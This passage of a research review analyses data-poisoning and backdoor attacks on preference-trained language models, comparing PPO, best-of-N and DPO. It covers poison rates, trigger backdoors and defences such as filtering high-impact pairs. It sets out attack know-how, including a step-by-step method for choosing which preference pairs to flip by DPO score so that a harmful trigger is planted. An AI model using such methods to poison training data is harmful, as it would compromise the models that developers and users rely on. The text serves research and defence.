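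In their results by target, all twelve cases that started above 5.3% succeeded, but so did six of the twelve that started at or below that rate. A starting rate above 5.3% was therefore sufficient but not necessary in these experiments. The accuracy threshold was close to necessary but not sufficient, since three attacks failed with accuracies of 87.1%, 91.6% and 94.0%. With 24 cases and a single policy model, neither number is likely to hold elsewhere.

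The meaning of the 5.3% is also unclear. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe the SFT figures as a share of samples in one place and as a share of top-ranked replies in another. The second description seems more likely to be right. Only 5.1% of the SFT examples for SHP contained the planted mention, yet the figure for praise of Pfizer after SFT was 29.8%, and a poisoned reward model choosing among 32 replies would produce that kind of jump. If the figures are shares of top-ranked replies, the rate in single replies was lower than 5.3%. It could be as low as 0.17% if the reward model always chose a mention when one was available.

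Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that already appears often in the clean policy's outputs, such as a very common brand. They didn't run that experiment; they trained every policy on the attacker's replies during SFT.

### Re-ranking with a clean reward model

To find out how much of the effect depended on the poisoned reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the poisoned policies' replies. After SFT and after the first round, the clean model selected few replies with planted mentions, even though the policy was writing them and the poisoned model ranked them higher. The clean model selected such replies often only once most of the replies contained a planted mention.

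This suggests that the poisoned reward model caused the early growth, while the SFT data supplied the first mentions. It also suggests that drawing the SFT and reward-model data from separate sources could be a defence. But Baumgärtner and colleagues only used the clean reward model to re-rank finished outputs and did not train any policy on its selections, so the test doesn't show how three rounds with a clean reward model would have changed a policy with poisoned SFT data.

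The headline figures come from replies ranked by the poisoned model, so they may overstate how often the policy itself writes the mention. The test resolves this concern where mentions approached 100%, because the clean model picked them too, which means the policy must have been writing them most of the time. The concern remains for figures in the middle of the range, since 20% could come from a policy that writes the mention in fewer than one reply in a hundred.

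### PPO can carry poison too

The best-of-N result might not carry over to PPO, because the two methods differ in several ways. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to be vulnerable because the reward rose throughout their training, but they didn't test it. Wang and colleagues did use PPO. Their policy started from SFT on Alpaca, a clean instruction dataset, so any poison could reach it only through the reward model.

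RankPoison is a method for selecting which preference labels to flip. With 5% of the pairs flipped, the mean reply length of a LLaMA 7B policy grew from 63.1 to 85.6 tokens (words or parts of words), an increase of 36%. The poisoned policy gave a longer answer than the cleanly trained one to 73.1% of test prompts. The share of harmful replies rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

As a control, Wang and colleagues flipped the same number of pairs, chosen at random from those in which annotators had rejected the longer reply. Mean length rose to 73.5 tokens, and harmful replies rose to 13.7%. Because every flip still rewarded length, the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing pairs carefully but doesn't show what ordinary labelling mistakes would do.

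The contrast was sharper on the harmless subset of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. RankPoison raised the mean reply length by 30%, from 42.3 to 55.1 tokens, while randomly flipping the same number of labels left it almost unchanged at 42.5.

Poisoning barely changed the reward model. In the main experiment, the clean reward model scored the longer of two replies higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. On average, a mild preference for short replies became no preference, yet the policy's answers grew by a third. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr found that at a 4% poisoning rate, the reward model misranked about 70% of triggered pairs but the policy did not change.

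Length is an easy target for PPO because some replies in any set are longer than others, so there are always longer replies to reinforce. Wang and colleagues also tried a trait that their clean model rarely showed, by flipping 5% of labels to favour replies with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks was 1.7% in the clean policy's output and 76.3% in the poisoned policy's. That effect is as large as most of the best-of-N results, and PPO produced it without poisoned SFT data.

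Wang and colleagues don't claim that PPO amplified the poison, however. They compare a policy trained on poisoned preferences with one trained on clean preferences, but don't report how long the replies were before PPO. The gap between 63.1 and 85.6 tokens therefore shows that the poison had an effect after PPO, but not how much PPO added to it. They list the indirect route through the reward model as a limitation that makes their attack less effective. At 1% poison, neither selected nor random flips produced longer answers more than half the time, which they interpret as robustness at low poisoning rates. More epochs of PPO strengthened the attack, as a second epoch did for Rando and Tramèr.

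Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier and much smaller demonstration in *BadGPT*. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned 10% of the reward model's data with the trigger "cf". The attack succeeded in 97.2% of cases on the reward model and 98.4% on the policy after reinforcement learning. The slight rise isn't evidence of amplification, because the two figures come from different models doing different tasks. The policy also only had to swap one word for another, and it would already have been producing both regularly. The attacker in this scenario controls the whole training process, whereas a dishonest annotator controls only some labels.

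### Two meanings of "strengthen"

Part of the disagreement with Rando and Tramèr comes from different baselines. They compared the policy with the reward model and found that the policy had absorbed less of the poison. Baumgärtner and colleagues compared the policy with its own earlier versions and found more of the planted behaviour each round. Both findings can hold in the same training run.

The exact optimum of the RLHF objective shows how. Suppose that all replies with the target behaviour earn $\Delta$ more reward than those without it, and that the policy starts by showing the behaviour with probability $p$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a constant:

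$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the odds increase by a factor of 7.4. A behaviour that starts at 5% rises to 28%, and one that starts at 0.1% rises to 0.7%. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour several times more common in both cases, but in the second case a test on 224 prompts would yield fewer than two examples on average.

Shapira and colleagues show that when rewards vary within each group, the change is still proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the behaviour's starting frequency. This product is close to zero if the policy almost never or almost always shows the behaviour. The starting frequency therefore limits how far the policy can move, and the reward determines the direction.

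The two studies also generated text differently, which widens the gap. Rando and Tramèr used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so a harmful reply with a probability of 1% would almost never appear. Baumgärtner and colleagues drew 32 samples and used the poisoned reward model to select one, which could raise the same 1% to 27.5%. The same policy could therefore look safe in the first study and badly poisoned in the second. Greedy decoding doesn't always hide the effect of poisoning, though. Wang and colleagues used it for their main results and found a similar increase in length when they sampled instead.

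### Does starting frequency explain the conflict?

The most natural explanation is still that training can reward only what the policy already writes. A safety-trained model often writes replies of above-average length but rarely writes harmful ones, so PPO should reinforce long replies more easily than harmful ones.

Evidence from the best-of-N experiments fits this explanation reasonably well. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the frequency of mentions after SFT correlated strongly with their frequency in later rounds. On HH-RLHF, praise started at 3.1% to 13.9% and criticism at 0.3% to 2.4%, even though the SFT data contained equal numbers of planted replies for each. Praise then took over completely, while criticism had mixed results. But the reward models had also learned praise better, with an average accuracy of 95.2% against 80.4% for criticism, so these experiments can't separate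 the two possible causes.

The best support for this explanation comes from PPO runs that changed the starting policy directly. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the preference pairs did almost nothing until they also put a few harmful answers into the SFT data. This is close to a controlled test, but poisoned SFT data may do more than make harmful answers more frequent. For example, it might also teach the model to recognise the trigger.

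Starting frequency alone can't explain the differences in the table. Praise for refugees on HH-RLHF and praise for Coca-Cola on SHP began at almost the same frequency, 3.1% and 3.2%, with reward-model accuracies of 95.4% and 94.0%. After three rounds, praise for refugees had risen to 99.7% and praise for Coca-Cola to 6.1%.

The accuracy figures may hide the difference. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured accuracy with planted replies written by PaLM 2. On SHP, even a clean reward model preferred those to the original human replies about 65% of the time, compared with only 22% on HH-RLHF. Some of the 94.0% for Coca-Cola may therefore reflect a preference for PaLM 2's writing, which would not raise the score of a mention written by FLAN-T5. If so, the policy's own mentions of Coca-Cola scored too low to beat 31 other replies, and starting frequency matters only in combination with how highly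 the reward model scores what the policy writes.

The number of chances to earn a reward also matters. The HH-RLHF training set has 43,835 prompts, so best-of-32 covered about 1.4 million replies per round, and any of them could mention the target. If 1% did, there were about 14,000 mentions to select from, compared with the estimate earlier of about 21 harmful replies for PPO at 5% poison. Two behaviours that start out equally common could therefore end up with very different outcomes simply because one attack applied to every prompt and the other to a twentieth of them.

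Three further differences make it hard to credit starting frequency with the contrast between these studies:

- **SFT data.** Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned it in every run. So did Rando and Tramèr in their main experiments, yet their SFT models did not answer harmfully on unfamiliar prompts with the trigger. Only Wang and colleagues kept it clean throughout.
- **Algorithm.** Best-of-N had no KL penalty and ran for three rounds. PPO made smaller adjustments under a penalty, usually for one epoch.
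- **Target.** A brand name can be added to an otherwise ordinary reply, and an exclamation mark costs one token. A harmful answer has to replace a refusal, which the rest of the safety data is training the policy to give.

An experiment that varied only the starting frequency would keep the poisoned reward model fixed, run PPO and best-of-N from several SFT models that show the target behaviour at different known rates, and count the behaviour in single, unranked replies. None of these studies ran this experiment. Sanderson and colleagues came closest, using PPO and one kind of target.

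If the explanation is right, developers can partly test for the problem before reinforcement learning begins by sampling the policy and counting how often it praises a particular brand or writes at unusual length, since reinforcement learning could strengthen behaviour that is already common the most. The test is much less useful against a backdoor, because the policy might show the behaviour only after a trigger that the developers don't know.

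## The case that DPO is more fragile than PPO

PPO can reward only replies that the policy itself generates. If that is why it resists small amounts of poison, DPO should be easier to attack, because the reply the attacker wants is already in the dataset and every pass over the data trains the policy on it. In line with this, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, 2025) planted a harmful backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the pairs. They contrast this with the 4% or more that PPO needed in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

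The finding has considerable support. In the dataset that both studies used, 0.5% is only about 212 pairs. The attack worked to some degree on all three models tested (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B), and standard filters for anomalous data missed most of the poison. If the algorithm explains the difference, a developer who switches from PPO to DPO because it is simpler to run also makes the attacker's job eight to ten times easier.

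### Choosing pairs with a clean DPO policy

The low figure depends on choosing the right pairs to flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues choose them in six steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model with SFT and keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Train a DPO policy on the clean dataset.
3. For every pair, compute the clean policy's preference margin, which they call the DPO score.
4. Rank the pairs by score and keep the top 0.5%, or whatever share the attacker can afford.
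5. Add the trigger to the prompts of those pairs and swap the chosen and rejected replies.
6. Train a new DPO policy on the dataset with these pairs altered.

Suppose the clean policy has a margin of 2 on the shed pair and 0.1 on a pair of equally bland refusals. The attacker flips only the shed pair.

Pathmanathan and colleagues justify the score with DPO's gradient, a scalar weight multiplied by a vector. They ignore the vector, which takes a lot of compute to calculate, and describe their choice as maximising the error of clean training. Flipped pairs with high margins do have large weights under the clean policy. But the new policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. The weight alone therefore can't explain why these pairs are so effective from the start.

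*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a better explanation using a simplified model. It analyses log-linear policies, which choose each reply with a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of features. Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference in features between the preferred and rejected replies. The gradient of the DPO loss on a correctly labelled pair is $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$, where $z$ is the margin. Flipping the label changes the gradient to $\beta\sigma(z)v$, a difference of exactly $\beta v$ whatever the policy has learned so far.

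In the same model, the DPO score of a pair works out as

$$z_{\text{clean}} = (\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})^\top (\beta v).$$

The score measures how far flipping a pair shifts the gradient along the path that clean training took from the reference model. Since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, flipping a high-scoring pair pushes the policy back along that path. Random flips push in many directions and partly cancel out. This explains why selecting pairs by score helps, but not by how much, because real networks are not log-linear and adding a trigger changes the features.

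Label noise may also matter. A clean reward model disagreed with about 27% of the test labels, so some random flips probably train the policy to be safer after the trigger. High-scoring pairs are more likely to contain one clearly harmful reply and one clearly safe one.

More elaborate ways of selecting pairs did not strengthen the attack further. Pathmanathan and colleagues also ranked pairs by how strongly their gradients pointed in the average direction, which beat random selection but not the DPO score. Using this ranking to narrow a larger set of high-scoring pairs to 0.5% of the data reduced the attack's effect on Mistral after five epochs from 1.62 to 0.55. Spreading the flips across different kinds of prompt made little difference.

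### How much 0.5% poison does

The table shows the main results. Each number is the gap in harmfulness, measured with a clean reward model, between replies to prompts with and without the trigger. A larger gap means a stronger backdoor. "Selected" means chosen by DPO score.

| Model | Poison | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5% selected | 0.78 | 2.09 | 2.18 | 2.46 |
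| Llama 2 7B | 1% selected | 1.32 | 2.42 | 2.84 | 2.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% random | 0.41 | 1.67 | 3.09 | 3.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% random | 2.12 | 2.26 | 3.61 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% selected | 0.29 | 1.36 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% selected | 3.59 | 4.32 | 4.34 | 4.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 4% random | 1.63 | 2.19 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 5% random | 1.57 | 2.57 | 3.07 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.5% selected | 2.65 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 2.49 |
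| Gemma 7B | 1% selected | 5.33 | 5.14 | 5.24 | 5.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 4% random | 4.72 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 5.25 |
| Gemma 7B | 5% random | 5.90 | 6.01 | 5.85 | 6.27 |

The results have no error bars, but the runs with 0.1% and 0.5% random poison give a rough idea of the noise. Their scores range from −0.20 to 0.67 with no clear trend. By that standard, 0.5% selected poison had no detectable effect on Mistral after two epochs, and its effect on Llama 2 was barely distinguishable from noise. From the third epoch on, the effect is clear on all three models.

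Pathmanathan and colleagues say that 0.5% selected poison has a similar effect to 4–5% random poison. That is fair for Llama 2, where the selected poison beat 4% random poison after two and three epochs and fell somewhat behind later. But on Mistral it never matched 4% random poison. On Gemma it had about half the effect of 4% random poison, although it still scored higher than on Llama 2 at every epoch.

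The evidence for 1% is stronger. On Mistral, poisoning a selected 1% of the data worked better than poisoning a random 5% at every epoch, and on Gemma it worked about as well as poisoning a random 4%. Selection therefore reduced the amount of poison needed by a factor of four to eight, depending on the model and the length of training.

GPT-4's ratings of the Llama 2 replies depend even more on the number of epochs. On its scale, 1 is a refusal, 3 is a reply that engages with the request without being plainly prohibited, and 4 contains explicitly prohibited content. With 0.5% selected poison, the average was 2.09 after two epochs, close to the 1.99 for random poison at the same rate, but it rose to 3.42 after five epochs. With 4% selected poison, the average was already 4.18 after two epochs.

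Without a trigger, the attack was far weaker. On Mistral, flipping the labels of 25% of the pairs, chosen by DPO score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which on average removes all information about which reply people prefer. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider flipping 25% impractical. The case for DPO's fragility is therefore about backdoors, and it assumes an attacker who can edit prompts as well as labels.

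### The comparison mixes two attacks

The 0.5% figure for DPO comes from poisoning selected pairs, while the 5% figure for PPO comes from poisoning random pairs. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned random pairs, DPO also needed about 4–5%. In the preprint, they conclude that DPO "didn't show an additional vulnerability compared to PPO" to random poisoning. They omit this from the discussion in the published version, and in the abstract they compare 0.5% for DPO with 4% for PPO without mentioning that the pairs were chosen differently.

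The DPO and PPO results on random poison match most closely for Llama 2 7B, the model both studies used. After two epochs of DPO, the backdoor score was 0.41 at 4% poison and 2.12 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr's policy, trained for one epoch of PPO, also failed to learn the backdoor at 4% and learned it at 5%. If PPO's threshold came from a shortage of harmful samples, DPO, which doesn't sample, should have had a lower one. The agreement may be a coincidence, since each result seems to rest on single runs, but it is some evidence against the view that sampling explains PPO's robustness.

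However, the claim that random poison affects both methods equally is also weaker than it looks. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested random poison at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4% and 5%, which leaves a gap between 1% and 4%. On Gemma, random poison produced a score of 1.8 by the fifth epoch at 1%, and 4.72 by the second epoch at 4%. DPO's threshold on Gemma could be 2%, well below the PPO figure, but PPO's threshold might also be lower on that model.

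In an appendix to the preprint, Pathmanathan and colleagues compared PPO and DPO directly. They poisoned 10% of the pairs at random and trained with both methods, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. For PPO, they trained the reward model for one epoch and then the policy for one epoch. DPO had two epochs because it learns its reward implicitly as it trains the policy. The two methods gave similar results. This is better controlled than a comparison across studies, but 10% is about twice the threshold for either method. Two algorithms with thresholds of 2% and 5% could easily give similar results at 10%.

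### Would selection work against PPO?

Choosing which pairs to poison exposes a weakness specific to DPO only if it works less well against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that it does, citing Rando and Tramèr's "oracle" attack, which poisoned the pairs with the largest harmfulness gap according to a clean reward model. They suggest that PPO's two stages of learning may protect it, but they didn't test this explanation. They leave finding an efficient selection method for PPO to future work.

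The oracle attack closely resembles selection by DPO score, because the DPO margin is a proxy for the gap in reward. Rando and Tramèr found the attack "very close to random poisoning" in its effect on the reward model's accuracy, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues measured text generated by the policy. So the evidence that selection fails against PPO comes from a different stage of training and a different measure than the evidence that it works against DPO.

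The reward-model results are also mixed. The oracle attack did slightly worse than random selection at 0.5% poison but much better at 3%, nearly matching random selection at 5%. Above that rate, the measure couldn't fall much further for either attack, so it is a poor way to compare strong attacks.

In theory, choosing which labels to flip should also work against reward models. If a reward model is linear in the same kind of fixed features, its loss has the same form as DPO's, and flipping a label again changes the gradient by a fixed amount, here $v$. An attacker could train a clean reward model and flip the pairs that most directly undo what it learned. The effect on the policy is uncertain, because PPO has to turn the distorted scores into text. Better-chosen flips won't help if the policy never writes harmful replies after the trigger, but if it sometimes does, a larger reward gap would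 give each of those replies more influence on training.

### What the attacker needs to know

Selecting pairs by DPO score is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs the model's weights. The attacker also needs the full dataset to rank every pair and alter the top-ranked ones. An annotator who sees only their share of the prompts can't do this, but someone who edits a public dataset before others download it could, if they can guess which model the victim will train.

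The guess may need to be accurate. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the highest-scoring pairs for their three models and found almost no overlap between Llama 2's pairs and those of the other two. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, far more than the 0.5% or so expected by chance, but most of their selected pairs still differed.

Overlap is an indirect measure of whether the attack would carry over to another model. Pairs that Mistral ranks highly might poison Llama 2 well even if Llama 2 would have ranked others higher, because they contain a clear contrast between a safe and a harmful reply. The direct test is to choose pairs with one model and train another on them. Pathmanathan and colleagues propose attacking closed models through open ones but report only the overlap. Until someone runs that test, the 0.5% figure applies only to an attacker with a copy of the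 victim's model, which attackers of a commercial developer would rarely have.

Yang and colleagues use the same structure to build a defence. In the log-linear case, the size of the change from flipping a pair is $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, whether or not someone has already flipped it. A developer can therefore compute it without knowing which labels are false, then remove the pairs with the largest values before training. This discards some clean data, and it helps most when the attacker has concentrated on those pairs. Their main analysis and experiments use log-linear policies, with only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a large language model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization* also has no PPO comparison in its analysis, and neither the attack nor the defence depends on DPO being the weaker algorithm.

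### A theoretical comparison points the other way

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many preference pairs an attacker has to add to a clean dataset to make the trained policy nearly match a chosen target. It assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features and policies are log-linear. It also assumes an attacker who knows everything about the training setting and can write a pair of replies with any desired difference in features.

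Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the target policy's parameters and $\bar n$ the number of clean pairs. Leaving out a rounding step, they prove that an attack on DPO needs at least

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\xi}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2 - \bar n, \qquad \xi = \max_x \frac{x}{1+e^x} \approx 0.28,$$

where $\epsilon'$ sets how close to the target the attacker has to get, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an extra penalty on the squared distance from the reference parameters. They combine this with an upper limit on the number needed against RLHF. The result is that DPO needs at least $\kappa$ times as many poisoned pairs as RLHF, where $\kappa$ grows with the distance between the target and the reference model. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF the further the attacker wants to move the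 policy.

This contradicts the usual view that DPO is the more fragile method, but the theorem is a weak guide to real training. It ranks the two methods only when $\kappa$ is greater than 1. Its lower bound also depends on the penalty $\lambda$, which the standard DPO loss doesn't include. With $\lambda = 0$, the bound is negative and so rules nothing out. Even with $\lambda = 1$ and no feature vector longer than 1, the bound for a dataset of 42,537 clean pairs is above zero only if the distance to the attacker's target exceeds about 109. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative when the target is close or the dataset is large, but they expect real attackers to choose distant targets.

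A more basic difficulty is that the RLHF learner in Nika and colleagues' theorem finds the best policy for its reward model exactly. PPO has to search for that policy by sampling. The theorem leaves out this search, which is the main candidate for what protects PPO from small attacks. The theorem's attacker also writes new pairs instead of flipping existing labels, and Nika and colleagues leave label flipping to future work. Their analysis does show that skipping the reward model isn't enough to make DPO the easier target in every setting. If DPO is more fragile in practice, the explanation has to involve how the two methods are trained.

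### DPO can learn a preference without acting on it

The argument for DPO's fragility assumes that a policy trained directly on the attacker's text will write similar text. An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* suggests that it often doesn't. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the attack aimed to make the model criticise AI when users hadn't asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the chosen reply was hostile to AI and the rejected one gave similar information neutrally. The experiment trained policies with DPO for one epoch on HH-RLHF data, 10% of which was poisoned.

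| Model | Prefers the hostile reply, before DPO | Prefers the hostile reply, after DPO | Writes hostile replies, before DPO | Writes hostile replies, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

The preference columns give the share of poisoned training pairs for which the model assigned the hostile reply a higher probability than the neutral one. The writing columns give the share of the model's replies to new prompts about AI that were hostile. The gap between the two shares was wider for Qwen.

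The researchers suggest that this gap may arise because DPO's objective is relative, so the margin can grow without the attacker's reply becoming likely. They also tested attacks through SFT, which raises the probability of the planted text directly. These attacks succeeded in 82–100% of cases with 2–10% poisoned data. The tasks were different, so the algorithm may not explain all of the contrast with DPO, but the contrast is still evidence against treating DPO as ordinary supervised training.

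Some of the gap between ranking and writing may simply reflect memorisation. The experiment measured preferences on the training pairs but behaviour on new prompts, so the models could have memorised the rankings without learning the general rule. Measuring the ranking on new pairs would settle this. The experiment also ran each configuration only once, for one epoch, which is fewer epochs than Pathmanathan and colleagues used for any of their reported DPO results.

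The attacks also had different targets. HH-RLHF's harmless subset contrasts safe and harmful replies throughout, and the attacker only has to reverse that contrast after the trigger. Hostility to AI is a new behaviour that most of the data doesn't cover. DPO may therefore be fragile when an attacker reverses the main preference it is learning, but fairly robust when an attacker tries to add an unrelated behaviour.

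### Other forms of preference optimisation

Baumann applied the jailbreak backdoor to DPO and three related methods, and questioned the robustness of all four. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with one that targets a fixed margin. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than pairs. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage and uses no reference model.

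Comparing DPO with IPO and ORPO can help find the cause of any fragility in DPO. On a single flipped label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the false margin grows, while IPO's loss starts to rise once the margin passes its target. If unlimited margins cause the fragility, IPO should be more robust than DPO at the same poison rate. If training on the attacker's text causes it, IPO should be about as vulnerable as DPO. If the explanation from the AI-criticism experiment is right, a poisoned preference should also show up more readily in the output of a model trained with ORPO than with DPO, because ORPO includes an SFT term that raises the probability of the chosen reply.

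Studies that test only DPO and its variants can't show whether PPO is safer. *TPO* (2026) compares DPO with more robust versions after flipping 10–40% of the pairs, either at random or by margin. It measures how accurately each method ranks replies, not what the policy writes. Fu and colleagues' benchmark covers many more models but also trains them with DPO. Sanderson and colleagues tested both algorithms and found that clean training with either one suppressed a backdoor planted during SFT. However, removing poison already in the model may depend on different things from resisting new poison.

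### An experiment that would decide the claim

A fair test would start PPO and DPO from the same SFT model, trained on clean data, and give them the same poisoned preference pairs. PPO would use the prompts from those pairs, including the triggers, so that the trigger appears equally often in training for both methods. The poison rates should include 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, to cover the gap in existing results.

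The choice of which pairs to flip needs the most care. Both DPO and PPO should be tested on random flips, flips chosen using a clean DPO policy and flips chosen using a clean reward model. This would show whether flips chosen to attack one algorithm also work on the other, and it would avoid comparing the best attack on DPO with the simplest attack on PPO. The design needs 180 policy runs: two algorithms, three ways of choosing pairs, six poison rates and five random seeds.

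An epoch of PPO and an epoch of DPO can change a policy by very different amounts, so equal numbers of epochs don't guarantee equal amounts of training. Researchers should save several checkpoints from each run and compare those that are equally far from the reference model and equally safe on prompts without the trigger. Otherwise, PPO could seem more resistant to poison only because its policy has barely changed or answers every prompt with a stock phrase.

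For the main measure, researchers should sample several replies to each new prompt, with and without the trigger, and count the harmful ones the same way for both algorithms, without first using a reward model to select replies. They should also record how PPO's reward model and the DPO policy rank new triggered pairs, and how often the SFT model writes harmful replies before preference training. These measurements would show whether an attack failed because training didn't produce the false preference or because the preference didn't make the replies harmful.

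DPO would be more fragile than PPO, for this model and dataset, if clearly less poison were enough to corrupt it when each faced the most effective of the three attacks. A gap even with random pairs would suggest that training directly on the attacker's replies makes DPO more vulnerable. If the gap appeared only with selected pairs, the weakness would be that an attacker can predict which flips will matter, and developers could remove much of this weakness by keeping the model and the full dataset private. If there were no gap, the current 0.5% and 5% figures would reflect how researchers chose the pairs, and developers would have no reason to prefer PPO as a protection against poisoning. Repeating the PPO runs from an SFT model that already writes some harmful replies would test whether any advantage PPO has survives when the policy produces more of these replies for the reward model to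 reward.

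## Whether larger reward models, policies and datasets change the result

The PPO and best-of-N poisoning experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters and at most about 350,000 preference pairs. Commercial developers have used larger models and datasets. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), describes a 6B reward model used to train policies of up to 175B. Meta's *Llama 2* report (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models of up to 70B and about 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected. These models are several generations old, so the reports show that production training can be larger than the experiments, but not how large it is now.

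A larger reward model may learn a trigger more or less easily, a larger policy may act on it more or less often, and a larger dataset may dilute the poison. Few experiments have varied reward-model size, and those that varied policy size have produced conflicting results. The best evidence on dataset size comes from outside preference training.

### Larger reward models don't resist poison better

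Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B reward models at the same poison rates. The clean 13B model ranked 76.3% of triggered pairs correctly, and the clean 7B model ranked 73.3% correctly. Completely reversing their rankings would lower accuracy to 23.7% for the 13B model and 26.7% for the 7B model, so the table shows how far each model moved from its clean accuracy towards a complete reversal.

| Poison rate | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
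|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66% | 59% |
| 1% | 67% | 65% |
| 3% | 75% | 89% |
| 4% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 97% | 90% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% |

Neither size is consistently safer. The 13B model's accuracy fell less at 0.5% poisoning, much more at 3%, and slightly less again at 4%. More poison shouldn't restore accuracy, so the smaller drop at 4% probably reflects chance differences between training runs. Rando and Tramèr see no clear role for size and say larger models need testing.

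Baumgärtner and colleagues found that reward model size mattered only when the poison was hard to learn. They replaced their 3B reward model with a smaller one, FLAN-T5 Large, whose size they give as 770M in one place and 330M in another. In 80.4% of cases on HH-RLHF, the 3B model scored a planted reply criticising the target above the reply people had chosen. The smaller model did so in 53.8% of cases. For planted praise, the figures were almost the same (95.2% and 93.4%). On SHP, which contained more planted pairs, size made little difference even for criticism.

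The smaller model was only 1.3 points less accurate on clean HH-RLHF pairs, so a developer comparing the two on ordinary test data would hardly notice a difference. Yet the larger model had learned the harder of the attacker's preferences much better. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that using a smaller reward model doesn't generally work as a defence. They didn't run best-of-N with the smaller models, so the effect on generated text is unknown.

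An argument that larger reward models should be safer comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed 6B "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against those smaller models. Past a certain point, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, because the policy was exploiting the smaller model's errors. When the trained reward models were larger, the gold score peaked higher and fell less.

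That result doesn't apply to poisoned data. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, every label came from the gold model, so a reward model that matched the labels better also matched the goal better. In a trigger attack, the poisoned labels contradict the goal. If every triggered pair marks the harmful reply as better, a reward model that makes fewer errors on its training data will reverse its preferences more completely when the trigger is present. A larger model could help the defender if it memorised the poisoned pairs individually without learning what they had in common, but the results at 7B and 13B show no sign of this.

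The tested sizes include 6B, the size of the reward model that OpenAI described in 2022. For a pipeline like InstructGPT's, the experiments differ from production more in policy size than in reward model size.

### PoisonBench compares 22 policies

Rando and Tramèr found that 7B and 13B policies became vulnerable at the same poison rate when trained against the same 7B reward models. Two sizes from one family are too few to show a trend. PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, covers many more sizes, but it compares them only under DPO, so it can't show how size affects PPO.

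Fu and colleagues ran two kinds of attack. In the first, they asked GPT-4o-mini to work Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration into the chosen reply, and they added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt. They poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, or about 4,800. In the second, they used UltraFeedback and tried to make replies worse in helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. They added the trigger and swapped the two replies in 3,098 pairs, 5% of the data. They favoured pairs of similar overall quality because those swaps are harder to notice.

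The table covers the six model families that have more than one size among the benchmark's 22 models. The insertion figures are the percentage-point rise in the share of replies that mention the target, averaged over the four targets. The quality figures are the average drop in the scores given by a separate reward model.

| Family | Sizes | Insertion | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
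| Qwen-1.5 | 4B, 14B | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |

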